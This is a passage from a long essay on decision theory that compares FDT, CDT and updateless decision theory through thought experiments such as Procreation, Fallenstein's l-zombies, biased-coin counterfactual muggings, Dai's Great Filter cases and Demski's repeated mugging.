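A critic replies in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that somebody can rig a world so that rational people do worse than irrational people. If so, neither the fate of CDT's followers in Procreation* nor the misery of FDT's followers in the original case proves that they choose badly. Schwarz says that which theory does better depends on how you measure success. He prefers to compare how agents do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose, but he admits that he can't prove this is the right test.

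Readers of Schwarz's post questioned whether the story is possible. If your father had you to secure his own existence, his father must have reasoned the same way, and so on back through the family. The first ancestor had no such reason, so he would have stayed childless and nobody after him would exist. In reply to a similar objection, Schwarz said he had claimed only that you have reason to believe your father faced the same choice, not that he actually did.

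His answer keeps the story consistent, but makes it harder to be sure that your choice and your father's are linked. Suppose you have confidence c that he would have decided exactly as you do, and think that otherwise he would have had a child anyway. With Heighn's values, having children is worth $100,000 and not having them is worth (1 − c) × $1,000,000, so under FDT you should choose the miserable life only if c is above 90%. If that life were worth $900,000, c would only have to be above 10%. It is also unclear how to work out c. To apply FDT, you have to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give, and Schwarz complains that FDT's inventors never explain how to tell what else would then be different.

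One of Heighn's readers objected to Procreation*, as others had to Prometheus, that you already exist. The reader argued that FDT beats CDT there only if you care about how many branches of reality you exist in, which may be a matter of preference. Heighn answered that if you exist and must decide as your father did, you will have children, and so you don't follow CDT. You can predict your choice from this, but it doesn't give you a reason to have children, which is what you need when you're deciding. FDT's only reason is that the policy makes you exist in more of the worlds you started with, since you would be happier without children in every world where you exist.

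## Should you reason as if you might be someone who never exists?

In Procreation, followers of FDT choose a miserable life because the other policy would probably mean never being born. It seems odd to give any weight to worlds where you were never born, since anyone thinking about the problem must have been born. Fallenstein uses the idea of the l-zombie to try to show that you can't always dismiss those worlds so easily.

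### A mind that nobody runs

The name "l-zombie," short for "logical zombie," comes from philosophical zombies, imaginary beings with ordinary human bodies and brains who behave exactly as we do but have no conscious experience. An l-zombie has no body either. Suppose a computer program would reproduce everything a certain person would think, including "I think, therefore I am," if anyone ran it. But nobody ever runs it, and no brain ever carries out the same steps, so the person is never conscious.

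L-zombies are possible only if human thought is computable, a computation must physically run to produce consciousness, and some possible people never exist anywhere. Fallenstein doubts the last condition because the universe may be large enough to contain every possible human brain, but doesn't think we can be certain that it is.

If there are l-zombies and you refuse to treat your experiences as evidence that you physically exist, you should conclude that you are almost certainly an l-zombie. This is because, unless the universe is enormous, only a tiny fraction of possible human experiences ever happen. One objection is that your world seems to follow simple laws, and simple worlds deserve a high prior. Fallenstein replies that nobody has worked out the exact laws, and that a program that is never run could start with false memories of the evidence for those laws. Even if the real world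 does have simple laws, your only reason to think they would ever produce you is your own experience, which you have refused to count as evidence.

Fallenstein finds this conclusion unacceptable and defends the usual one by treating "I think, therefore I am" as a policy. Every mind that computes the thought, real or not, follows the same policy. If the policy is to conclude that you exist, l-zombies will be wrong, but nobody will experience their mistake. Everyone who consciously has the thought will be right, so Fallenstein provisionally endorses the policy.

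This is an unusual way to defend a belief, because it shows only that the policy does no harm when it gives the wrong answer. Pust would say that the belief needs no defence, since nobody could rationally doubt it. But if you rely on Fallenstein's defence, it matters whether an l-zombie's mistake is always harmless.

### The biased coin

What an l-zombie would do affects the real world only when somebody real predicts it and acts on the prediction. In Fallenstein's example, a version of the counterfactual mugging, Omega predicts what you would do on one result of a coin toss and acts on that prediction if the other result comes up.

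The coin has only a 1/1000 chance of landing heads. Omega tells you that it landed heads and lets you choose whether to save or destroy humanity. (Omega would save humanity by creating a Friendly AI, a powerful artificial intelligence that acts in humanity's interests.) Before the toss, Omega predicted your choice. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have saved humanity only if it had predicted that you would choose destruction on heads.

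| Your policy if Omega says "heads" | Heads (1/1000) | Tails (999/1000) | Prior probability that humanity is saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save humanity | saved | destroyed | 0.001 |
| Destroy humanity | destroyed | saved | 0.999 |

If you update on what Omega has told you, you ignore the tails column and choose to save humanity, whereas an updateless agent chooses to destroy it.

On tails, you may well be alive, but Omega doesn't tell you that the coin landed heads, so the version of you who hears this is an l-zombie. Fallenstein argues that the process making your decision has no evidence about the coin, because as a mathematical object it is the same in both worlds and gives the same answer in both. Omega carries out that answer on heads, but on tails Omega has predicted it and does the opposite. If the answer is to save humanity, based on the reasoning "I am hearing this, so the coin landed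 heads", then humanity dies on tails. The l-zombie's mistake is no longer harmless, so Fallenstein's defence of updating doesn't apply to this choice.

In a variant from *SUDT*, which Fallenstein credits to the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh, Omega doesn't need to predict anything. It puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses the same coin. On heads it asks all of them to name a side of the coin, and on tails it asks only one of them, chosen at random. Humanity survives if everyone who is asked names the side that came up.

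If Omega asks you, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads, because you were certain to be asked on heads but had only one chance in a million of being asked on tails. Yet humanity's prior probability of survival is 0.001 if everybody's policy is to say "heads" and 0.999 if it is to say "tails". On tails, the version of you who hears the question is almost certainly an l-zombie, but someone real hears it and reasons as you do.

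Discussing a similar case with copies, a reader objected that you could update and still give the better answer if you remembered that you were only partly responsible for the result. In Psy-Kosh's case, a million people share the responsibility if the coin lands heads, and one person has all of it if it lands tails. Dividing each result's value by the number of people responsible for it cancels the update exactly and makes "tails" the better answer. This doesn't help with the original biased coin, because you are the only person choosing if it lands heads.

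### A coin tossed a million years ago

In April 2010, Fallenstein had argued that the only good reason to act updatelessly was that you would want to turn yourself into an agent that does. If you expected to meet Omega tomorrow, you would want to change yourself today into someone who would choose destruction on heads, because this gives humanity a much better chance.

But suppose Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned the star Alpha Centauri purple if it had landed tails. Nobody has ever seen a purple Alpha Centauri, so you could never have expected to gain anything by becoming someone who chooses destruction in this case. Fallenstein concluded in 2010 that you should choose to save humanity.

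*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes this way of becoming updateless more generally. An agent starts with a theory that updates, such as EDT, and at the first opportunity commits to the policy that seems best by its current beliefs. If the original theory is X, the essay calls the result "Son of X". The agent's commitments depend on what it believed when it made them, so an agent that already knows Alpha Centauri's colour won't commit to giving up humanity for the sake of a world where the star is purple.

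You could try to backdate the commitment. A comment under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* imagines someone who isn't yet convinced by updatelessness, but resolves that if they ever are, they will use the prior they have today. Once convinced, they might also ask what they would have resolved at fifteen. This could recover some bets that they have since learned they would lose. It doesn't help with the ancient coin, because they could already see at fifteen that the star wasn't purple. They would have to go back to a time before they knew anything about the world, when they couldn't have made a resolution.

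By February 2014, Fallenstein had changed position and thought that choosing destruction was most likely correct even with the ancient coin. The earlier argument assumed that you know you aren't an l-zombie. If the coin had landed tails, nobody with your memories of an ordinary sky would exist, but the decision process, given those memories, would still have an output, and Omega would act on its prediction of that output. So you can't infer "I exist" from "I think" and then conclude that the coin landed heads. Fallenstein had also found that every attempt to make the earlier view precise went wrong when your choice could affect whether you exist, as it does in the button case.

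The 2014 argument drops the requirement that someone once had a motive to become updateless about the ancient coin. If you think a reason for acting must be a reason for somebody real, you can still hold the 2010 view. One commenter on the 2014 argument reasoned similarly about the ordinary biased coin, claiming that a rational agent would already have committed itself to destruction and be unable to do anything else. The commenter concluded that if you find you can still choose to save humanity, you are not such an agent and should save humanity.

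### Is it bad news if the danger is still ahead?

Fallenstein wrote the 2010 argument partly in reply to Dai, who had used a similar case to make a claim about human extinction. The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it so rare for lifeless matter to develop into a civilisation that spreads through space. The filter may be early, perhaps because life hardly ever starts, in which case we have already passed it, or it may be late and still ahead of us. Bostrom hoped that probes would find no trace of life on Mars, because finding any would suggest that life starts easily and the filter comes later.

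In *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (2010), Dai questions whether we should hope for an early filter. He first imagines that Omega will toss a fair coin, either one minute from now or in five years, and wipe out humanity if it lands heads. Five years from now, you choose when the toss happens, and Omega predicts your choice in advance. You would now want your future self to choose the later toss, because everyone would live five years longer if the coin lands heads. Dai thinks your future self should choose it too.

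In his second case, Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system a million years ago, predicted whether you would press a certain button, and tossed a fair coin. On tails, it did nothing. On heads, it set the device to destroy the Earth just after you press the button if it predicted you would press it, or immediately if it predicted you wouldn't.

Let h be the value of human history so far and f the value of humanity's future if it survives. Pressing is worth h + f/2 by the prior, because history so far happens on either result and the future happens only on tails. Refusing is worth (h + f)/2, because neither happens on heads. Pressing is better by h/2, so Dai would press, assuming human history so far has been worth having.

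If you update on your existence, refusing looks better instead, by f/2, because if you exist and are someone who refuses, the coin must have landed tails and humanity is safe. One commenter pointed out that the two cases differ because you could commit before the later toss, whereas nobody could have committed before Omega hid the device. Fallenstein's 2010 view depends on the same difference.

Dai concludes that learning that the filter is late shouldn't count as worse news than learning that it is early. We would choose a late filter if we could, and a universe with one has somewhat more life in it. He thinks late filters seem worse to us because we focus on what we expect to experience, and a late filter makes us more likely to experience doom.

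Several readers replied that a better choice can still be worse news. One reader would prefer a late toss to an early one, other things being equal, but would prefer an early toss known to have landed tails to a late one that could land either way. We know that we have survived everything so far, so news of a late filter lowers our expectations for the future without improving the past. Another reader gave the example of waking up to learn that you had bought a lottery ticket while drunk and won, which is good news even though buying the ticket was a bad decision.

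Dai answered that winning is good news only if you stop caring about the copies of you that lost in other branches of reality. That makes sense if those copies are as real as you are. If they are merely possible, nobody lost, and you can be pleased about winning without neglecting anyone.

Another commenter said that the commitments they might have wanted to make before the universe began had little to do with what they should call bad news now. After replying, Dai admitted that he didn't really know why we call anything good or bad news, and so might be wrong about late filters.

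The disagreement makes less difference to policy. Hanson used SIA to argue for spending more on preventing late filters. Dai thinks a utilitarian who follows UDT can justify the same spending, because copies of us are more common in universes with late filters, so the money would do good in more places.

### Choosing one thing and believing another

By 2014, Fallenstein agreed with Dai about which filter to choose, but still thought nobody should be happy to learn that the filter was late. Similarly, Fallenstein thinks that when Omega tells you about the biased coin, you should choose destruction and be deeply sad about it.

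If you are conscious when you hear that the coin landed heads, then it did land heads and humanity is about to die. You have little reason to feel cheerful, even though your policy had a 99.9% chance of saving humanity. If the coin landed tails, humanity is saved, but only an l-zombie hears that it landed heads, so nobody experiences the l-zombie's cheerfulness. One reader insisted that people who have made a good moral choice and saved humanity should feel happy about it, but anyone who can feel happy at that moment is in the heads case, where humanity dies.

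Fallenstein therefore recommends updateless choices together with updated beliefs, and wants the updated beliefs in order to know what the physical world is probably like. Someone who always chooses by the prior doesn't need them to make decisions, although Fallenstein expects them to be useful in the intermediate calculations of an AI designed this way.

Treating choices and beliefs differently is harder if the only case for updating your beliefs is that l-zombies' mistakes do no harm. Suppose that on tails Omega destroys humanity if it predicts that you would *believe* it when it said "heads". The l-zombie's false belief is then as harmful as its choice was in the original case, so Fallenstein's defence would no longer support believing that you exist and that the coin landed heads. But it would be strange if your evidence for heads depended on whether Omega punishes belief. Fallenstein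 needs a reason for the belief that doesn't depend on its consequences, and anyone who wants an accurate picture of the world seems to assume that such a reason exists.

### Can a program that never runs make a mistake?

Many of Fallenstein's readers objected that an l-zombie can't wrongly believe that it exists, because it doesn't believe anything. The program produces the thought "I exist" only when someone runs it, and then it is no longer an l-zombie and the thought is true. One reader accused Fallenstein of mixing two imagined situations, taking the program's output from one where somebody runs it and its lack of consciousness from one where nobody does. Another compared the l-zombie to a calculator that nobody ever switches on, which will never display the sum of 6 and 9 however well it is made.

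The main reply was that a decision procedure has an output even if nobody runs it, just as pi has a googolth (10^100th) digit even if nobody calculates it. The first reader answered that whether a program is conscious, unlike pi's digits, does depend on whether someone runs it. Somebody else observed that statisticians have long asked what would have happened if a farmer had used a certain fertiliser on a certain field. They can study this without supposing that the resulting harvest exists.

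Both sides seem partly right. Strictly speaking, an l-zombie doesn't make a mistake. But there can still be a fact about what you would choose if Omega said "heads", and Omega can act on that fact without anyone having made the choice, which is all the biased coin example requires.

The objection does rule out reading the argument as a real doubt about whether you are an l-zombie. If l-zombies never think, you can tell that you aren't one, because you are thinking. The claim that you might be one must instead mean that your decision procedure has the same output in both worlds and that you should choose with both in mind. Dai's logical consequences already implied that the output is the same. Someone who updates can accept that and still ask why the tails world should count once they know that the coin landed heads, so the dispute about the original counterfactual mugging remains.

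Other readers doubted that Omega could predict you without running you. Someone replied that you can often guess what people would do from what they have written, and so was fairly confident that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky would pay in the counterfactual mugging. You can also predict a program's output without having its code. If you have seen it turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200, you will expect it to turn 10,000 into 20,000. And you can work out what a missile-launching program would do by reading its code, without launching any missiles.

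The sceptics answered that a sufficiently detailed analysis of a program amounts to running it. In one reader's dialogue, Bob says he hasn't installed anything that runs JavaScript, only something that reads the code and displays what the output would have been, and Alice can't see the difference. But another reader pointed out that a predictor may not need that much detail.

With the biased coin, Omega needs to predict only slightly better than chance. Fallenstein's Omega destroys humanity if it can't make a confident prediction, but suppose it acts on its best guess instead, and that on tails its guess is right with probability q. Choosing to destroy humanity then saves it with a prior probability of 0.999q, and choosing to save humanity saves it with a prior probability of 0.001 + 0.999(1 − q). Destruction is the better policy if q is above about 50.05%. Omega could reach that accuracy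 by knowing you slightly, without running anything like your mind.

If Omega does run a conscious simulation of you, destruction is still the best choice, but for a different reason. Omega makes its prediction before the toss, so it runs the simulation whichever way the coin lands, and the simulation always hears that the coin landed heads. Hearing this no longer rules out tails. Under bare exclusion, the probability of heads stays at 1/1000. SIA raises it only to about 1/500, because both the simulation and the real you hear "heads" if the coin lands heads, and only the simulation does if it lands tails. You might be the simulation, as in Cooper and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, so even someone who updates should choose destruction. Omega can't be completely honest in this version, though, because it has to give the simulation false information about the coin.

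### What counts as existing?

Christiano suspects these cases are confusing because people misuse the word "exist". He imagines two copies of himself, A and B, where B gains $2 if A gives up $1. If only one of them exists, it seems strange for A to pay for B's benefit. But B receives the money because of what A would do, so Christiano asks in what sense A doesn't exist in B's world. He suggests that "discard the worlds where you don't exist" should perhaps mean "discard the worlds where your decision has no effect".

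With that definition, updating on your existence could never lead you to ignore a world that your choice affects. You would still consider the tails world in the biased coin case and the early destruction of the Earth in Dai's second case. One reader agreed that this kind of update would never change what you do, and concluded that it would be simpler not to update at all.

The definition also requires very little for someone to exist. Suppose a couple decide against a second child because they think the two children would fight. What the second child would have done has affected the world, so by Christiano's test that child has some claim to exist. But the second child was never born, and there is nobody whose happiness the parents could have considered. You can use a definition of this kind to decide which worlds to include when choosing a policy, but you still need the ordinary definition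 of existence to know who can be helped or harmed in them.

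## Should the prior in updateless decision theory be conditioned on being an observer?

If you choose by policy, you still have to decide which worlds to include when you compare policies. You could include every world you can conceive of, or take your own existence for granted and be updateless only about what you have learned since.

People have proposed four answers. The first is to keep every world at its full prior weight, as Dai's original version of UDT does. Fallenstein had adopted this view by 2014. The second is to condition the prior once, on your own existence, and be updateless about everything later. Fallenstein's 2010 view was close to this, and so is DiGiovanni's advice that an agent who stops updating should keep the prior it has when it stops. The third, which Dai suggested in a comment on Fallenstein's button case, is to keep all the worlds but care less about those where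 you don't exist. The fourth is to continue updating on everything, as DiGiovanni does, and make binding commitments when you can.

These views lead to different choices in a variant of the counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it creates you and asks you for $100. On heads, it never creates you, but it gives $10,000 to a charity if it predicted that you would have paid. You value a dollar for the charity as much as a dollar for yourself. Under the full prior, paying has an expected value of $4,950, as in Nesov's original. If you first condition on existing, you rule out heads, so paying only loses you $100.

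### What would you condition on?

"I exist" could refer to several different pieces of evidence. You might condition on there being some observer somewhere, on your existing as you were just before Omega spoke to you, or on your existing with everything you now experience. These lead to different choices in the charity mugging and in three earlier cases: Nesov's counterfactual mugging, the ancient coin that would have turned Alpha Centauri purple on tails, and the button that Omega hands out according to its prediction.

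| What you condition on | Charity mugging | Counterfactual mugging | Ancient coin | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some observer exists | pay | pay | destroy humanity | refuse |
| I exist, as I was before Omega spoke | refuse | pay | save humanity | refuse |
| I exist, with everything I now experience | refuse | refuse | save humanity | press |

Conditioning the prior on there being at least one observer changes nothing, because every world in these cases contains one. It could matter only if your policy affected whether anyone existed at all.

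If you condition the prior on everything you now experience, there is no evidence left for you to decline to update on. Doing this again at every moment is ordinary updating, and if you also treat your choice as evidence, you press the button.

The middle row is a distinct position. Under it, you pay in Nesov's mugging because you exist whichever way the coin lands, and you refuse to press the button because Omega wakes you in all four worlds. But you already remember an ordinary star before Omega mentions the ancient coin, so you leave out the purple star.

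This position also avoids some of the stranger results of choosing by policy. You take both of Prometheus's boxes and stay childless in Procreation, because you no longer favor a policy for having brought you into existence. But you have to condition by bare exclusion, because if you used SIA and then counted everyone who decides with you, you would count the extra people twice, like the buyer in the incubator who pays up to 4/5.

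An obvious objection is that if you condition on existing, you might as well condition on the coin having landed tails, since you know both. Pust's argument suggests a reply. If no state of knowledge would let you rationally doubt that you exist, then even a prior based on the least possible knowledge already assigns probability 1 to your existence, though it can still assign less than 1 to tails.

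That supports conditioning on very little. A prior conditioned only on "I exist" doesn't also assume that Alpha Centauri looks ordinary, so it excludes the purple star only if somebody who grew up under that star couldn't have been you. Fallenstein would also reject treating existence as special, because your decision procedure gives the same output whether or not anyone runs it.

### How far back a commitment reaches

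The usual argument for fixing the prior at some point in your life comes from self-modification. As Fallenstein argued in 2010, if you expect to meet Omega tomorrow, you have a reason to modify yourself today so that you will follow the policy that looks best today.

Dai adds a reason for making yourself updateless in general instead of committing to particular acts. Your future self may have more time or computing power to work out the best act, so you might want to fix the standard it uses and let it choose the act.

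But the policy that looks best today depends on your current beliefs, which already take account of everything you know. The argument can justify being updateless only about what you learn after the modification. You have known that you exist for as long as you have known anything, so the argument can't give you a reason to restore probability to a world in which you were never born. In the charity mugging, your first chance to modify yourself comes after the coin has landed tails, and by then you expect to gain nothing from becoming someone who pays.

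*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes a similar limit. Even if you made a general commitment, cared about counterfactual worlds and suspected that you were Omega's simulation, you probably wouldn't become updateless about logical facts you knew from the start. The same may be true of your existence, which isn't a logical fact but which you have known for just as long.

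Dai isn't sure that the prior should date from the modification. If you were running a well-defined decision theory, you could use it to choose which prior to keep, but people decide partly by philosophical argument, which might yet favour an earlier prior. DiGiovanni replies that updating isn't a mistake from your own standpoint, though it may look like one to an imaginary predecessor who had to choose before knowing who you would be. Another reader objects to giving any one moment so much authority, and asks whether you would have wanted your ten-year-old self to have it.

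*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a different motive by treating updateless advice as cooperation with your past self. This could explain why you might keep to a plan you never made binding. It doesn't help in the charity mugging, where you have no past self to cooperate with.

An early prior may also leave out possibilities that you hadn't thought of. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that you revise your prior when you become aware of such a possibility, then re-evaluate your plans using the revised prior. This lets you correct an oversight without going back to ordinary updating, but it wouldn't restore worlds where you don't exist if you had left them out deliberately.

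### Cohesive decision theory

Christopher Meacham, who examined the rule of matching credence to an ur-prior, has also proposed a close academic counterpart of UDT. He calls it cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem, and a decision problem consists of your current credences, your current utilities and the acts open to you. The value of a strategy S is

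CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

where the sum runs over all worlds, iu(w) is the utility you initially gave to world w, and ic(w : S) is your initial credence in w on the supposition that you follow S. If you read the supposition as ordinary conditional probability, you get an evidential version of the theory, and if you read it causally, you get a causal one. You then perform the act that the best strategy assigns to your present problem.

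In Meacham's theory, as in UDT, what you have learned can change your act but not which strategy is best. Unlike Dai, Meacham does not assume that you are an algorithm whose output can appear in many places.

Meacham developed the theory in response to cases such as Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is worth taking, but if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden. If Eve follows CDT, she accepts every piece and is expelled, though she could have stopped after a hundred pieces and had most of the apple.

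Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne hold that this doesn't count against CDT, because an agent who could bind herself in advance would avoid the disaster. Meacham replies that an agent who can bind herself faces a different problem, with more options. Being omniscient would also be useful, but that doesn't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

His answer doesn't undermine DiGiovanni, who points out that Sleeping Beauty can avoid Briggs's sure loss if she can commit on Sunday, but also denies that a Beauty who can't commit makes a mistake. *Against dynamic consistency* applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. Your earlier self wins if the predictor expects you to take one box, but by the time you choose, the prediction is fixed and you gain nothing by taking only one. DiGiovanni sees no independent reason to measure winning from any standpoint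 but that of the person deciding.

A possible objection is that in every decision you carry out an earlier intention, even if you formed it only a moment ago. DiGiovanni replies that usually nothing relevant has changed since then, or else forming the intention was the decision and nothing is left to decide. On a related view, called time-slice rationality, your present and future selves are like two people who can each act reasonably and still leave both worse off.

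Under Meacham's theory, whether worlds without you should count depends on what "initial credence" means. It could mean the first credences you ever had, which give no weight to worlds without you because you already existed when you held them. Meacham finds this reading arbitrary and prefers the credences you should have if you had no evidence at all. Those would give weight to worlds without you, unless Pust is right that no credence can leave your existence in doubt. Meacham credits Dennis Whitcomb with a third option, using the initial credences of an ideal person in your situation, but it isn't clear whether that person could doubt your existence.

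People often ask Meacham why anyone should act on initial credences instead of current ones. He replies that they beg the question if they assume that what makes an act reasonable is that it maximises expected utility by your current credences. He defends the theory by its verdicts, but admits that some are odd. On his theory, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar should go there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects to give in once there.

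### Caring less about worlds without you

Instead of excluding the worlds where you don't exist, you could count what happens in them at a fraction d of its normal value. Setting d to 1 gives you the full prior, while setting it to 0 means you don't care about those worlds.

Suppose the charity in the charity mugging receives G dollars instead of $10,000. Paying is the better policy if

1/2 × (−100) + 1/2 × d × G > 0

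which means that d must be greater than 100/G. Dai's example was a gain of $101, for which d must be above about 0.99. With a gain of $10,000, it need only be above 0.01. So you can care very little about worlds without you and still pay at Nesov's stakes, but at Dai's you have to care almost as much as if you existed there.

The threshold is lower for the ancient coin than for the button. If V is the value of saving humanity, choosing to save it on heads is worth 0.001 × V, and choosing to destroy it is worth 0.999 × d × V. The discount d applies to the second value because nobody with your memories exists under a purple star. Destruction is better if d is above 1/999, or about 0.001. In the button case, the threshold for refusing was about 0.999, assuming you apply the discount to worlds where you exist but don't have the button.

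If d describes what you care about, it can't be a mistake about evidence, but it has the same trouble as the pseudo-Bayesian rule when your policy affects whether you exist. Take the earlier case in which Omega creates you only if it predicts that you will press a button, with 99% accuracy. The world is worth 10 to you and pressing lowers your utility by 1. If d is 0.5, pressing is worth

0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 10 = 8.96

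and refusing is worth

0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.5 × 10 = 5.05

so you press. If you subtract 20 from every utility, pressing is worth −10.94 and refusing is worth −5.05, so you refuse. To use a discount, you therefore have to say which worlds are worth exactly zero, and not just which are better than others. Somebody with a real view about that can do so, but ordinary preferences between gambles don't supply the answer.

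You also have to define a world without you. If it means a world where a particular person is never born, the set of worlds you discount stays the same throughout your life. If it means a world where nobody has your present experiences, the set grows with everything you see, which brings back a milder form of updating through your values. You would then value the heads world fully before Nesov's toss, discount it afterwards, and refuse a $101 mugging that you had earlier wanted to accept.

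### Selfish values

Dai considered a discount because he doubted that a fully updateless agent could have the kind of selfish values people seem to have. Such an agent can care more about one copy of itself than another, but only for reasons that don't change with what it observes. It therefore can't care about "me" if who "me" refers to depends on its observations.

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers three ways to design a selfish agent. You could make it value its own perceptions, like AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the reward it expects to receive. You could build a detailed description of the agent into its values when you create it. Or you could have it start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anybody who hasn't made the same one.

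An agent that values only its perceptions refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging, and so does one whose concern narrows as it observes. Both would want to change themselves if they expected the mugging. The agent with a built-in description of itself doesn't have this problem, but people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves.

Dai gives a simpler example of the conflict. Somebody is about to copy you, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Beforehand, you want the chooser to pick the two units, since either copy might be you. But if the chooser cares only about its own pleasure, it will take the one unit for itself.

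You could resolve the conflict by freezing your values as they are now, with a description of yourself built in. An AI that judged its design by its current values would do this. A person might instead decide that letting observations narrow their concern was a mistake, and go back to their earlier values. If they went back to before their first observation, they would no longer be selfish at all. Dai doesn't know which course is right.

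One reader replied that you don't need a description of yourself, because you can point instead. A number stored in a computer can mark a position in a file without describing what is there, and it keeps marking the right place as long as it stays on that computer. This is a plausible account of how people manage to be selfish in everyday life, but it leaves open what you should value in a world where nothing does the pointing. The natural answer is that the pointer picks out nobody there. If so, a purely selfish person is indifferent to worlds that lack her and will refuse to pay in the charity mugging even with the full prior.

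Someone else asked how an agent that has forgotten who and where it is could know what it cares about. Another commenter said that choosing a prior amounts to choosing a less informed agent to follow, and that this agent is no use if it knows too little to have preferences anything like yours. This limits how much you should forget, but it doesn't require you to remember that you exist, because someone who didn't know whether you were born could still know what you would have valued.

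### Worlds where your goals are cheap

Another objection is that an updateless agent might give away everything it has for the sake of worlds where its goals are easier to achieve. Suppose you want only paperclips. In one world lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and in the other the reverse is true. You find yourself in the lollipop world. A stranger who wants only lollipops tells you that, before finding out which world was real, she committed to giving all her resources to people like you in the paperclip world if they would give her all of theirs in this one. She now asks you for everything you have.

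Suppose your resources would make 10 paperclips here, hers would make 1,000 in the other world, and the two worlds had equal prior probabilities. Handing everything over has an expected value of 1/2 × (−10) + 1/2 × 1,000 = 495 paperclips, so an updateless agent does it and ends up with nothing. Conditioning on your existence doesn't prevent this, because you exist in both worlds.

The commenter who devised the case thinks you should accept some bargains like this one, and it looks like a fair trade if the stranger would really have kept her side. You can refuse if you think she is lying, or if your prior gave the other world too little weight. The commenter also says it would be absurd to give everything to someone who wants to maximise pain just because pain happens to be easy to produce here.

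The problem is harder if you are also updateless about your own goals. You might then have to make sacrifices for a world in which you cared about something very easy to get. Deciding whether a sacrifice was worthwhile would mean comparing a paperclip for one version of you with a lollipop for another, and there is no standard way to do that. Critics conclude that maximising expected value works only once an agent's values are fairly settled. This is a reason to fix your prior after you know what you care about, which is later than when you come into existence.

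### Paying for the same coin for ever

Abram Demski raises a related objection in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*. In his example, you pay Omega $100 in a counterfactual mugging. Omega returns a week later and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss, and it will keep returning every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that you would pay on tails.

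Each week's payment is worth $4,950 by the prior, just like the first. Demski assumes that you value later weeks less, to keep the total finite, but this reduces the cost and the benefit in the same proportion, so it never makes refusing better. An updateless agent therefore pays every week. After two years it has given Omega $10,400 because of a coin it has known all along landed tails. Demski expects readers to feel even more uneasy if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, because the other result is then mathematically impossible.

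The prior may also contain worlds that interfere with everything an agent does. Suppose that, before knowing anything, an agent had an even chance of ending up on Earth or in Lizard World, where the lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse counterfactual muggings to earn the reward in Lizard World, even though it knows it isn't there. The No-mega case has the same difficulty, but Demski concludes more broadly that an agent needs a prior covering many worlds to learn what kind of world it is in, and that such a prior will probably include some worlds that reward the agent for ignoring what it learns.

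Demski therefore considers a rule called Eventual Learning. At time t, you follow UDT using your prior, updated on everything you had observed by an earlier time f(t), where f(t) increases without limit. If f(t) is always a year before t, for example, you pay Omega for about a year and then stop. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, you keep paying, because you haven't yet updated on that week's toss. Your own existence would be among the first facts you updated on, so you would soon stop considering worlds where you don't exist.

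Demski also discusses treating the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. The negotiation would set each world's weight, so a fair coin might not count as 50-50. The tails world might agree to give up $100 a few times so that the heads world gets $10,000, without agreeing to do it forever. But in a single mugging, the tails world gets nothing in return, so the deal would have to be part of a larger one. He says nobody has yet worked out the details.

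An imaginary critic in the essay defends the full prior. The critic argues that an updateless agent accepts a loss in one world only because it expects a larger gain in another, so a rule that made it ignore the other world would cost it something it values, and it would want to modify itself to remove the rule. Demski answers that a gain according to the prior is a good reason only if the prior is good, and a very broad prior contains so much nonsense that an agent might well want to replace it. When he wrote the essay, he also knew of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches some basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT.

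You can trust beliefs you don't yet hold, contrary to the critic's claim that you have to trust your own prior because it is your best description of the world. Alice may not know Bob's opinions but still expect them to be more accurate than hers, because he has seen more of the evidence. Demski applies this to building an updateless AI. Suppose the designers want it to use humanity's prior, have narrowed the options to two, and know that acting partly on the wrong one would be disastrous. They would want the AI to find out which was right and drop the other. Demski thinks we are in the same position, because we don't know exactly what prior we should endorse.

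This is a good argument against treating an arbitrary early prior as final, but it gives no specific reason to exclude worlds without you. You exist however the repeated coin toss lands, and you would have existed in Lizard World, so you could condition on your existence and still face both problems. Someone who had thought carefully about which prior to endorse might still include worlds in which they were never born.

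### The four answers compared

The table uses the charity mugging for the two gains that Dai contrasted. "Conditioning once" means conditioning on your existence as you were before Omega spoke. The weight you give to worlds without you is d. In the button case, an agent that updates on everything can avoid the mistake by following CDT, or by having committed before Omega kidnapped it. Commitment doesn't help in the other cases, because the coin has already landed by the time you learn the star's colour or come to exist.

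| Answer | Ancient coin | Button | Charity gains $101 | Charity gains $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every world | destroy humanity | refuse | pay | pay |
| Condition once on existing | save humanity | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Care less about worlds without you | destroy humanity if d > 0.001 | refuse if d > 0.999 | pay if d > 0.99 | pay if d > 0.01 |
| Update on everything and commit when possible | save humanity | press under EDT without a commitment, otherwise refuse | refuse | refuse |

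## What changes if every possible world exists?

The four ways of setting the prior differ on worlds in which you don't exist, but all of them treat those worlds as mere possibilities. Some people think every possible world is real. If they are right, you can no longer infer from your existence which world exists, and a policy that gives up something in this world for a gain in another benefits somebody real.

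### Lewis's worlds and Tegmark's universes

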